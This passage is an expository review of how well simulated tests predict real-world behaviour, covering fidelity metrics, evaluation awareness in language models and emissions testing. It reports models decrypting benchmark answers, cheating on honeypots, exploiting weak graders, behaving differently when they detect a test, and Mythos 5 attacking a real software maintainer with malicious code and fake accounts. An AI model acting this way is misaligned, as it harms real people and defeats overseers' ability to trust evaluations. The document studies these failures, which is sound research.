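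Williams and colleagues chose symmetric error because they care less about the absolute size of an error than about misjudging a type of harm by a large factor. This measure can rank two errors in the opposite order from their absolute sizes, as it does for some of their own forecasts. In a hypothetical example, a simulation predicts that in 100,000 conversations a chatbot will give dangerous advice 2 times and invent a fact 130 times, but the real rates are 40 and 320. The forecast for invented facts is off by 190, against 38 for dangerous advice, but its symmetric error is only 2.5x, against 20x for dangerous advice.

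A ratio has no finite value if one of the rates is zero, which often happens with rare events. Williams and colleagues therefore apply Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K events in N samples as

(K + ½) / (N + 1)

If a simulation of 100,000 conversations contains no dangerous advice and 100,000 real conversations contain three cases, the smoothed rates are about 0.5 and 3.5 per 100,000, a sevenfold error.

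Smoothing can mislead when the samples differ in size. Suppose the simulation covers only 10,000 conversations and again finds no dangerous advice. Its smoothed rate is 0.5 in 10,001, or about 5 per 100,000. If 300,000 real conversations contain six cases, their smoothed rate is about 2.2 per 100,000. The symmetric error is only 2.3x, and the simulation appears to overpredict dangerous advice, although it never produced any. Both the forecast and its apparent accuracy come from the half-event that the formula added, which readers can notice only if they have the raw counts.

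Chance also affects rare events more. In 300,000 samples, a rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about six events and a rate of 40 per 100,000 to about 120. For independent rare events, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, which gives 41 per cent for the first rate and 9 per cent for the second. Together, these errors put the true ratio between about 9 and 45. Even a ratio of 9 would mean the simulation was badly wrong, but smaller errors are harder to interpret. If simulation and deployment both had a true rate of 2 per 100,000, two samples of this size would still differ by a factor of 1.5 or more nearly half the time. Because the measure cannot fall below 1x, chance can only make a perfect simulator look worse.

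For this reason among others, the symmetric error is awkward in statistical tests, and Williams and colleagues used a different score for theirs. The binomial negative log-likelihood measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast rate p is true:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest average score by stating the true rate. The next table compares the three measures for the chatbot, with 300,000 real conversations. The last column shows how much each forecast's score exceeds a perfect forecast's.

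| Behaviour | Forecast and real rate per 100,000 | Difference | Symmetric error | Excess log-likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice | 2 and 40 | 38 | 20x | 245 |
| Invented facts | 130 and 320 | 190 | 2.5x | 295 |

The likelihood score ranks the forecast for invented facts as slightly worse, because the larger number of real events is stronger evidence that the forecast was wrong. An evaluator can therefore test forecasts with one measure and describe them with another, and the two may rank different forecasts as worst. Neither measure accounts for how much harm each event does.

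### Agreement and false clearance

Rates describe a whole set of cases, but a developer often wants to know whether to trust a particular pass. To find out, evaluators run the same cases in simulation and in reality and compare the verdicts. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures for such pairs, which they applied to agents that control devices in a home. *Verdict fidelity* is the probability that the two verdicts agree. *False clearance risk* is the probability that a case fails in deployment, given that it passed in simulation:

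verdict fidelity = P(simulated verdict = real verdict)

false clearance risk = P(real failure | simulated pass)

High agreement can be worthless when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 real refund conversations fail. Simulator A passes all 1,000. Simulator B catches 40 of the 50 failures but also fails 60 conversations that went well. Simulator C correctly passes 20 easy conversations and gives no verdict on the rest.

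| Simulator | Verdicts given | Verdict fidelity | False clearance risk | Real failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 0 of 50 |
| B | 1,000 | 93% | 1.1% | 40 of 50 |
| C | 20 | 100% | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Simulator A agrees with reality more often than simulator B but detects no failures. Its false clearance risk of 5 per cent is the failure rate the shop would have had without any test. The shop should prefer B if an undetected failure is much worse than a needless investigation. Simulator C has perfect scores because it gives no verdict on any difficult case. To guard against this problem, Zhan and colleagues count every case left unjudged and publish the count beside the rates. They warn that otherwise a simulator that rarely clears anything, or an auditor who discards cases that are hard to observe, can show almost perfect agreement.

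Both measures hold only for the conditions of the comparison, including when the evaluator checks the outcome. A refund may count as a success one second after the agent requests it and as a failure three days later, when the bank rejects the payment. Zhan and colleagues require a new measurement whenever the scenarios, timing or equipment change.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, provide real verdicts of this kind. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The car passed if its centre always stayed more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian's centre. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent failed. The researchers then repeated seven of the tests in 23 runs on a track, using a real car and a moving dummy.

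| Simulated verdict | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Fail | 3 | 5 | 8 |

The verdicts agree in 19 of the 23 runs, or 83 per cent. One of the 15 simulated passes, or 7 per cent, was a false clearance. In that run the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy on the track, against 5.85 metres in simulation. With so few runs, a standard 95 per cent interval for the false clearance risk is 0.2 to 32 per cent. Simulated failures made up about a third of the track runs but only 2 per cent of the original tests, and ten of the 15 simulated passes came from tests that the researchers had picked because they were close to failures. These figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the verdicts would agree across ordinary right turns.

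The problem of choosing cases applies to every measure in this section. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by defining a self-driving car's probability of failure as an average over all scenarios, each weighted by how often it occurs on the road. Testers who concentrate on dangerous scenarios may find many faults, but they need these weights to estimate real risk from their results.

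### Waabi's realism score

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, has built an outcome-based measure of fidelity. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) defines a simulator as realistic if the driving software behaves in it as it would in the same situation on the road, regardless of how the simulation looks.

To measure this, Waabi's engineers record a real drive and reconstruct it in the simulator, including the weather, the road surface and the movements of other vehicles. The reconstruction sets up the opening of the scene. The same version of the driving software that drove the real truck then takes control, and the simulated traffic reacts to what it does, typically for tens of seconds. Finally, the engineers compare the path of the simulated truck with that of the real one:

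realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Urtasun reports that the company's simulator, Waabi World, scores 99.7 per cent by Waabi's own measurement, and calls on other developers to publish their scores. The five example manoeuvres in the announcement, mostly lane changes and merges, score between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent.

Urtasun argues for comparing pairs of drives because matching totals can mislead. A truck might brake hard equally often in simulation and on the road, but for different reasons. In simulation it might mistake something in a crowd for a pedestrian, while on the road it might mistake scraps of tyre for an obstacle. An engineer who used the simulator to look for the truck's faults would then find the wrong one. Comparing individual drives would show the truck braking in different places.

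The score is harder to interpret as evidence of safety. The published formula does not define what the distance is relative to. If it is the distance travelled, a truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds can be 1.5 metres from its real position on average and still score 99.7. A sideways error of that size would put a truck 2.6 metres wide over the line of an American motorway lane, which is about 3.7 metres wide, though the same error along the road is usually harmless. The average also hides brief, large errors. A simulated truck that follows the real path exactly for 18 seconds and is 15 metres away for the other two has the same average error, and those two seconds might include the collision.

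Fremont and colleagues' results show how much an average can leave out. They re-simulated four of their track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timings, and compared the car's simulated and real paths. Averaged over the whole path, the difference was about 0.9 to 1.4, in units that combine metres and seconds. A measure of the worst deviation gave 5 to 11. They concluded that their simulator was good enough to find tests worth running on a track, but not to guarantee the real car's safety. Outsiders could judge more easily which of these uses Waabi's simulator supports if Waabi published the worst deviation in each drive and how often the simulator reproduced near misses and emergency braking.

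### Errors that cancel

Simulated and real results can match because two faults offset each other, as the patient simulated customer and the overstrict grader do in the refund test. The match lasts only while the faults stay balanced. If the shop fixes the grader, the test becomes more faithful under the first view but less faithful under the second, because the customer's patience still inflates the score and the grader's strictness no longer lowers it.

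Errors can also cancel across cases. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites experiments by Seshadri and colleagues in which simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard retail tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 per cent of hard tasks in simulation and 50 per cent in reality, and in 80 per cent of moderate tasks in simulation and 70 per cent in reality. With equal numbers of each, both averages are 60 per cent, so the simulator looks accurate. If hard tasks rise to three-quarters of the total, the simulated average falls to 50 per cent and the real one to 55 per cent.

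A supporter of the second view can answer that outcomes should be compared in finer detail. The shop could report hard and moderate tasks separately or compare verdicts case by case, and either would expose the second kind of cancellation. Case-by-case comparison is less effective against faults that cancel within a single case. For example, a real customer might talk the agent into an excessive refund, so the real conversation fails. The simulated customer gives up too early, so the agent behaves well, but the strict grader still fails the conversation over a harmless detail, and the two verdicts match for unrelated reasons.

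To detect this, the shop has to change one part of the test at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did with the customers in τ-bench. Williams and colleagues similarly separated their forecast errors by source and found that the errors could point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The evaluator still measures outcomes, but uses them to check how closely each part of the simulation resembles its real counterpart.

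### From past systems to new ones

An evaluator can check a simulator's accuracy only on earlier systems, because an unreleased system has no deployment to observe. Sargent holds that developers usually cannot be very confident in a model of a real system they cannot observe. For a new system, the evaluator has to assume that the simulator will be as accurate as it was for earlier ones.

That assumption can fail even if the simulator works exactly as before. In the refund example, Simulator B catches 80 per cent of real failures and wrongly fails about 6 per cent of good conversations. With the old agent, 5 per cent of real conversations failed and the false clearance risk was 1.1 per cent. If a new agent fails in 20 per cent of real conversations and the simulator's error rates stay the same, the risk rises to about 5 per cent, so the shop would underestimate it if it relied on the old figure.

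A new system may also behave in ways that expose an old flaw. In the simulator that Kadian and colleagues studied, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it, while the real robot stopped on contact. This would make little difference for a robot that seldom touched walls, and the simulator might appear accurate if only outcomes were compared. But robots trained at large scale in the simulator learned to slide around obstacles and take shortcuts through places where no real robot could go. An engineer who had compared simulated collisions with real ones could have found the flaw before any robot exploited it.

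Sargent's distinction between simulations and empirical models helps explain why past accuracy is not enough. A simulation contains the causal relationships of the real system, while an empirical model, such as a regression, comes purely from data. The shop could fit a formula that predicts its last three agents' overpayment rates from the length of their messages. The formula might be very accurate for those three, but the shop would have little reason to trust it for an agent built differently. It would have more reason to trust a simulation that correctly represents how customers argue and how payments fail. Sargent also lists a method, proposed by Naylor and Finger in 1967, that combines the two kinds of evidence. Modelers build the model on theory and observation, test its assumptions where possible, and then compare its outputs with those of the real system.

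A supporter of the second view can still rely on a simulator's track record. If it has made good forecasts for many very different systems, that is evidence that it will do so for the next one, even if nobody can fully explain why. The evidence is weaker the more the next system differs from the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues find that self-driving research still lacks rigorous ways to measure a simulator's fidelity and convert it into a level of risk. Williams and colleagues caution that their forecasts, all for one family of models, are no evidence of accuracy after a sudden change in what a model can do. A change that let a model recognise the simulator would be especially serious, because the model could keep passing the test after its behaviour in real use had changed.

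## The third view: a test is faithful when the system cannot tell it from real use

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and decrypted the answers, so its score on those questions did not measure how well it could search.

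*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test. Supporters of the third view judge a test's faithfulness by what the system can detect, not by what the evaluator can. The online shop's refund agent sees customers' messages and its software tools' replies. It never sees the bank transfers, so a test can leave them out. But if every invented order number ends in three zeros, the agent can detect the pattern even if no engineer has noticed it.

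This view gives developers a rule that the first view lacked, which is to copy any feature that affects what the system observes. It also helps with unreleased systems, because the shop can mix records of old real conversations with test ones and ask a new agent to tell which are which.

### Total variation distance

A measure from probability theory, *total variation distance*, puts a limit on how differently a system can behave in the two settings. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in the test and Q(x) its probability in real use. The distance d is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event:

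d = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here A can be any set of inputs, and the sum runs over all inputs. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The sum is halved because each distribution's probabilities add up to 1. If the test gives some inputs more probability than real use does, it must give others less by the same total amount, and the sum counts both differences.

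Suppose the refund agent receives three kinds of opening message:

| Opening message | Share in the test | Share in real use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clear request | 50% | 30% | +20 points |
| Angry complaint | 20% | 30% | −10 points |
| Several problems at once | 30% | 40% | −10 points |

The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10), or 0.20.

Now take any behaviour, such as refunding too much, and let b(x) be the probability that the agent does it after receiving x. The agent is the same in both settings, so b is too. The difference between its rate in the test and its rate in real use is

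Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] × b(x)

Because b(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when b is 1 for every input that is more common in the test and 0 for all the others. The sum then contains only the positive differences, which add up to d, while the opposite pattern gives −d. The probability of any behaviour can therefore differ by at most d between the two settings. An agent that overpays every customer who is angry or has several problems, and nobody else, reaches this limit because it overpays in 50 per cent of test conversations and 70 per cent of real ones.

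The bound covers every behaviour, including those nobody thought to check, so it provides part of the assurance the first view was meant to give about unforeseen tests. However, it applies only to what the agent does, not to what happens afterwards, such as a bank rejecting a payment. It also covers only one response to one input. In a long conversation, later messages depend on the agent's earlier ones, so an evaluator has to compare whole conversations.

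The same distance limits how well anyone can detect a test. Suppose a detector sees a single record that is equally likely to come from the test or from real use. Its best strategy is to answer "test" whenever the record is more common in the test. If A is the set of such records, the detector is right with probability

½ P(A) + ½ [1 − Q(A)] = ½ + d/2

For the shop's opening messages, the best detector labels a message "test" if it is a single clear request and "real" otherwise. It is right 60 per cent of the time.

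In practice, evaluators don't have the best possible detector, so their detector's accuracy gives only a lower bound on d. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, d must be at least 0.98, which shows that the test is distinguishable from real use. If it is right half the time, d could be close to zero, or the detector could be poor.

This problem is worse for rare harms. The chatbot in the earlier example gives dangerous advice in 40 of every 100,000 real conversations, or 0.04 per cent. To rule out a test that misses this behaviour altogether, an evaluator would need to show that d is below 0.0004. At that threshold, even the best detector is right only 50.02 per cent of the time. Distinguishing that score from guessing with reasonable confidence would take about 25 million records, and the result would still apply only to the detector used.

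### A plausible record and a representative mix

Many evaluators apply a looser standard and require only that each test record look as if it could be real. The shop could meet this standard by testing the agent on 1,000 genuine messages from its angriest customers. The agent would have no reason to suspect that any of them was part of a test, but it would fail far more often than in ordinary use.

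*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often publish, calls this an evaluation-deployment mismatch. In its example, a model designs a company's security systems in a test so realistic that the model takes the work for real. Its developers then use it in a different cybersecurity setting, where it acts differently. Total variation distance would detect the mismatch because it compares the whole mix of test inputs with that of real ones, but asking a model whether a record looks like a test would not detect it.

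### How often GPT-5.2 recognises a test

Williams and colleagues collected records of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 in real conversations, replays of real conversations and six groups of conventional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each complete record and judged whether it came from ordinary use or an evaluation. The researchers also used the model's written reasoning to count how often it reasoned that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) and how often it engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how people oversee and check its work.

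| Source of the records | Detector answers "evaluation" | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on a score | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, public coding tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
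| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector classified the conventional tests as "evaluation" at least 93 percentage points more often than it did real conversations. The total variation distance between the tests and the conversations is therefore at least 0.93, so almost any difference in behaviour between the two is possible.

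For the replays the difference is 0.26 points. With more than 200,000 records on each side, that is about four standard errors, so even the replays are probably not quite identical to real use. This detector would do no better than chance at separating replayed conversations from real ones. But it was used to answer a general question about evaluations, and a detector trained on labelled replays might do much better. Discriminator tests of simulated tools are stricter because they compare a real and a simulated record side by side. A small difference also doesn't guarantee good forecasts of rare behaviour. For the later GPT-5.4, replays put the rate of one misbehaviour at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real rate was 35.2, although the two rates differ by only 0.03 percentage points.

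Williams and colleagues found that the detector relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, distinguishes recognising a test from being sensitive to such surface features. The bound applies to both, because a model can respond to a file name as easily as to a considered judgement that it is being tested. The distinction matters more when fixing a test, since a file name is easy to change.

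Counting how often models mention being tested in their reasoning can miss recognition entirely. When asked, GPT-5.2 identified virtually every SWE-Bench record as an evaluation, although it never mentioned an alignment evaluation in its reasoning during the tasks. SWE-Bench tests coding ability, so the model had little reason to mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for recognition in the internal activity of six open models, using a simple classifier called a probe. In every model, the probe gave a random evaluation prompt a higher score than a random deployment prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two, but not that they act on it.

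Adding realistic detail may also do less than evaluators expect to hide that a scenario is a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. For example, no shop would ask its refund agent to audit the chief executive's emails, so adding an authentic company letterhead to that task is unlikely to help.

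### Which differences affect a decision

The distance d counts every difference a system could respond to, but any particular system may respond to only a few. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find which differences matter to software that drives a car. Such software has no concept of a test, but it can still react to something that appears only in computer-generated images.

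*Decisive Feature Fidelity* measures whether software bases its decisions on the same evidence in a real scene and a simulated copy. For example, a car's software might steer 20 degrees to the left in the real scene because it has detected a pedestrian, then steer the same way in the copy because it has missed the equivalent obstacle and is reacting to a road sign. Comparing only the steering angles would miss this difference because they match exactly.

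To calculate it, a second program searches for the smallest change to an image that would alter the software's output. It repeats the search several times from random starting points and averages the results into a map of the areas that matter most. The program makes one map for the real image and another for its simulated counterpart, reduces each to a 16-by-16 grid, and averages the squared differences between them. An image pair passes if the result is below a chosen threshold.

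Safaei and colleagues tried this on 2,126 pairs of images from KITTI, a set of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, a simulated copy of some of them. The three programs they tested predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. How closely a program's outputs agreed across a pair was only weakly related to how closely its evidence agreed, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.13. They also adjusted the simulated image in one pair to make the drivable-area program's outputs agree better. The output error fell by 74 per cent, but the difference in evidence grew by 16 per cent. This result comes from a single pair, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

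The measure helps with a weakness of the second view, that a simulated result can match a real one for the wrong reason. But the search for decisive areas is noisy, and a different search method might produce different maps. Safaei and colleagues also set their thresholds so that 90 or 95 per cent of the simulated images in a reference set would pass. A pass therefore means an image is within the range of most images from the same simulator, which could all be poor. A follow-up, *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), describes the maps as a diagnostic approximation rather than proof of what caused a decision. Another, *C-DFF* (2026), replaces the grid with recognisable parts of the scene, so engineers can more easily see what to correct.

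### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Language models can recognise most conventional tests, but an obvious test could still give the right answer if the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reported that removing evaluation awareness from a model increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. Anthropic scores each record from its automated audits from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal activity connects its awareness of a test to a specific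 choice. cheema reports that 43 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's records reached that level, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, but objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compares agents' success in safety evaluations with their success in similar decisions in production. It covers long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the evaluations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were in production. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models put on good behaviour for evaluators.

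Easier production decisions could explain part of the gap, since Hsu and Arnesen matched decisions by type and did not run identical cases in both settings. But they also ran an experiment within the evaluations, in which telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective of the evaluation, or an incorrect one, changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The wrong objective also appeared most often in the reasoning of the models with the largest gaps.

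*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a related pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open model. In its reasoning, the model sometimes treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as a test of its limits. It complied more often when it treated the request as a test of following instructions, by 24 to 46 percentage points. Both studies suggest that a model's behavior depends more on what it thinks evaluators want than on the mere fact of being tested.

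The finding that the word "evaluation" had no effect is harder to interpret. If Hsu and Arnesen's models recognised their evaluations as easily as GPT-5.2 recognised the conventional ones, the sentence gave them no new information. A test that a model already recognises cannot show how the model would behave if it believed it was in real use.

In a small LessWrong study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task that deliberately offers an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent when peralice added one sentence to the start of the prompt, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

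This agrees with OpenAI's result better than it first appears to, because the added sentence describes the test as a measure of behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. The difference between the two Fable models is a problem for evaluators because a finding about how one model reacts to tests may not hold for its successor.

peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task from a public coding benchmark whose scoring had flaws that nobody had planted as bait. The model exploited them. It had cheated in only about 10 per cent of runs across peralice's honeypot benchmark, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak grading about equally often. If that is right, the honeypots made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence was also the variation that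 peralice expected to be most revealing, so its effect is probably larger than that of a typical hint.

### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

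Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. It might have stopped if it had known they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Agents on long tasks work from a summary of their work so far, and the researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with a tool simulator in place of the internet.

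Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet after about four additions, when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Only an explicit instruction made a large difference. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs.

These results weaken the idea that a model's belief about whether the setting is real determines how it behaves. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the behaviour partly shaped the belief, because the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would also have one. Every clearly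 invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If a model reaches that conclusion in order to continue the task, its statements about being in a simulation are poor evidence that the simulation caused its behaviour.

The replays are limited evidence because they were simulations too. Mythos 5 may have noticed signs that its internet access was artificial, in which case the added information was false and the model had some reason to discount it. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often.

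They then ran eight models through 100 new simulated hacking exercises and counted two kinds of recognition separately. A model that believes its tools are fake may misbehave more, because nothing seems to be at stake, while one that believes evaluators are checking its conduct may misbehave less. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) likewise warns that recognition can lead a test to overstate or understate a model's safety.

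Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of these runs, and its reasoning mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2 per cent. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent, and stated in 89 per cent that its tool results were fabricated. Three newer Claude models attacked in at most 1 per cent of runs, but suspected an alignment evaluation much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those models are better behaved or better at recognising the test.

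Total variation distance is symmetrical, so developers could also reduce it by making real use look more like a test. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) suggests this as a protection against a model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it. Such a model would hesitate if it could never be sure. But in the incident above, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing the person as simulated, and a model like Mythos 5 might become more dangerous if real use looked artificial.

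### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The OpenAI and LessWrong experiments told models that they were in a test, while AISI told a model that its target was real. All of them began with artificial tasks that the models may already have recognised. A more decisive experiment would begin with replays of real conversations, which GPT-5.2 seldom takes for tests, and use those in which the model has an opportunity to cheat or exceed its instructions. Researchers would run each conversation unchanged and with one of several sentences added at random:

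| Added sentence | What a change in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant remark of similar length | The model reacts to any unusual text |
| "This is an evaluation" | Recognising a test is enough |
| The true objective of the evaluation | The model adjusts to what it thinks evaluators want |
| A false objective | The same, if behaviour moves in the opposite direction |
| A statement that the tools are simulated | The apparent absence of consequences matters |

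Added sentences are conspicuous, and a model may respond to them differently from evidence it finds for itself. Researchers could check for this by altering the model's recognition of a test internally. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem identified activity inside models that accompanies awareness of a test, then strengthened or weakened it. The case that recognition itself matters would be much stronger if weakening this activity in a conventional test changed behaviour about as much as adding "This is an evaluation" to a replay, but in the opposite direction.

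The experiment would have to be large to detect modest effects. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 34 to 7 per cent at the usual significance level, researchers need about 30 runs of each version. They need about 2,400 to detect a drop from 57 to 53 per cent, and many more if the misconduct is rare. They would also have to compare the model's rate of misconduct in the unchanged replays with its rate in real use. If the two rates differed, the experiment could show how the model responds to labels, but not how much its conduct in an ordinary test differs from its conduct after release.

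## The fourth view: only measurement in real use settles the matter

The first three views rely on real data at some point. Engineers qualify a flight simulator against flight records, Sargent's ranges of accuracy apply to comparisons with the real system, and a detector of tests needs real conversations to compare with artificial ones. Supporters of the fourth view conclude that evaluators should measure the behaviour they care about in real use. If the online shop needs 1,000 real refund conversations to check its simulator's predictions of overpayments, it could count the overpayments in those conversations instead. The simulator may still help engineers find faults, but its result is a forecast until real use confirms it.

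A second argument is that a simulator can become less accurate after someone has checked it, as European car emissions tests did over more than twenty years.

### Laboratory and road emissions

Technicians measure a car's official fuel consumption and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed schedule of speeds. Europe long used the New European Driving Cycle, which lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometres. The drive was gentle, with the air conditioning off and 26 seconds to reach 50 kilometres an hour. The fixed schedule lets buyers and regulators compare cars fairly, which ordinary traffic would not.

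The real-to-laboratory ratio is a car's CO2 emissions on the road divided by its official value. Fuel use gives almost the same ratio, because CO2 emissions are nearly proportional to the fuel burned. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, has tracked the ratio for years, largely from fuel records that drivers keep. ICCT (2017) put it at about 1.09 for new cars in 2001 and 1.42 in 2016.

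The laboratory procedure changed little in those years, so its gentleness cannot explain the growth. Carmakers had a reason to improve the laboratory result in particular, because European CO2 targets apply to official values. They could legally choose favourable tyres and light versions of a car for the test. They could also fit technology that saves more fuel in the laboratory than on most roads, such as a system that stops the engine at red lights.

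ICCT (2024) compared official and road emissions for petrol, diesel and ordinary hybrid cars before and after Europe introduced a new laboratory test in 2017. The new test lasts 30 minutes and includes higher speeds. To compare the two tests, ICCT divided the new official values by 1.21.

| Cars built in | Official value (g/km) | On the road (g/km) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, old test | 146 | 172 | 1.18 |
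| 2022, converted to the old test | 118 | 162 | 1.37 |
| 2022, new test | 143 | 162 | 1.13 |

Under the old test, official emissions fell by 28 grams per kilometre, but road emissions fell by only 10 grams. The new test brought official values much closer to road emissions. CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) reported that ICCT expected the new test to cut the gap roughly in half, but warned that new loopholes could let it grow again. According to Clean Energy Wire (2024), the gap was 8 per cent in 2018. Over the next four years, official emissions fell by 7.3 per cent and road emissions by only 2.3 per cent, which widened the gap to about 14 per cent. An engineer who relied on a 2018 validation of the new test would have overestimated its accuracy in 2022.

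### Volkswagen and the road test

Most of the CO2 gap arose within the rules, but Volkswagen broke them to pass tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official test. The software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. It let the emission controls work fully when these matched a laboratory test and weakened them otherwise, which raised emissions to 10 to 40 times the permitted level. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

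Researchers at West Virginia University, working for ICCT, had found the discrepancy in 2014. They attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit many times over. The researchers did not know about the software, but the road measurements exposed the excess emissions anyway. To find the software by the third view's method, they would have had to guess that it might detect a test from the position of the steering wheel.

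In September 2017 Europe began to require a road test for new types of car. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes through towns, countryside and motorways. Regulators cap road emissions at a multiple of the laboratory limit, called the *conformity factor*. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, so the first factor, 2.1, allowed 168 milligrams on the road. The factor fell to 1.43 in 2020 and to 1.1, or 88 milligrams, for new types in 2023. Part of the allowance covers the lower precision of portable instruments, and the higher first factor also gave carmakers time to redesign their engines.

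The road test's rules still limit the temperature, altitude and style of driving, and a car could in principle detect these conditions. For fuel and CO2, Europe also collects data from everyday driving. According to the European Environment Agency, new cars since 2021 have had to carry meters that record their energy use and distance, and the European Commission must by law check the official values against this data.

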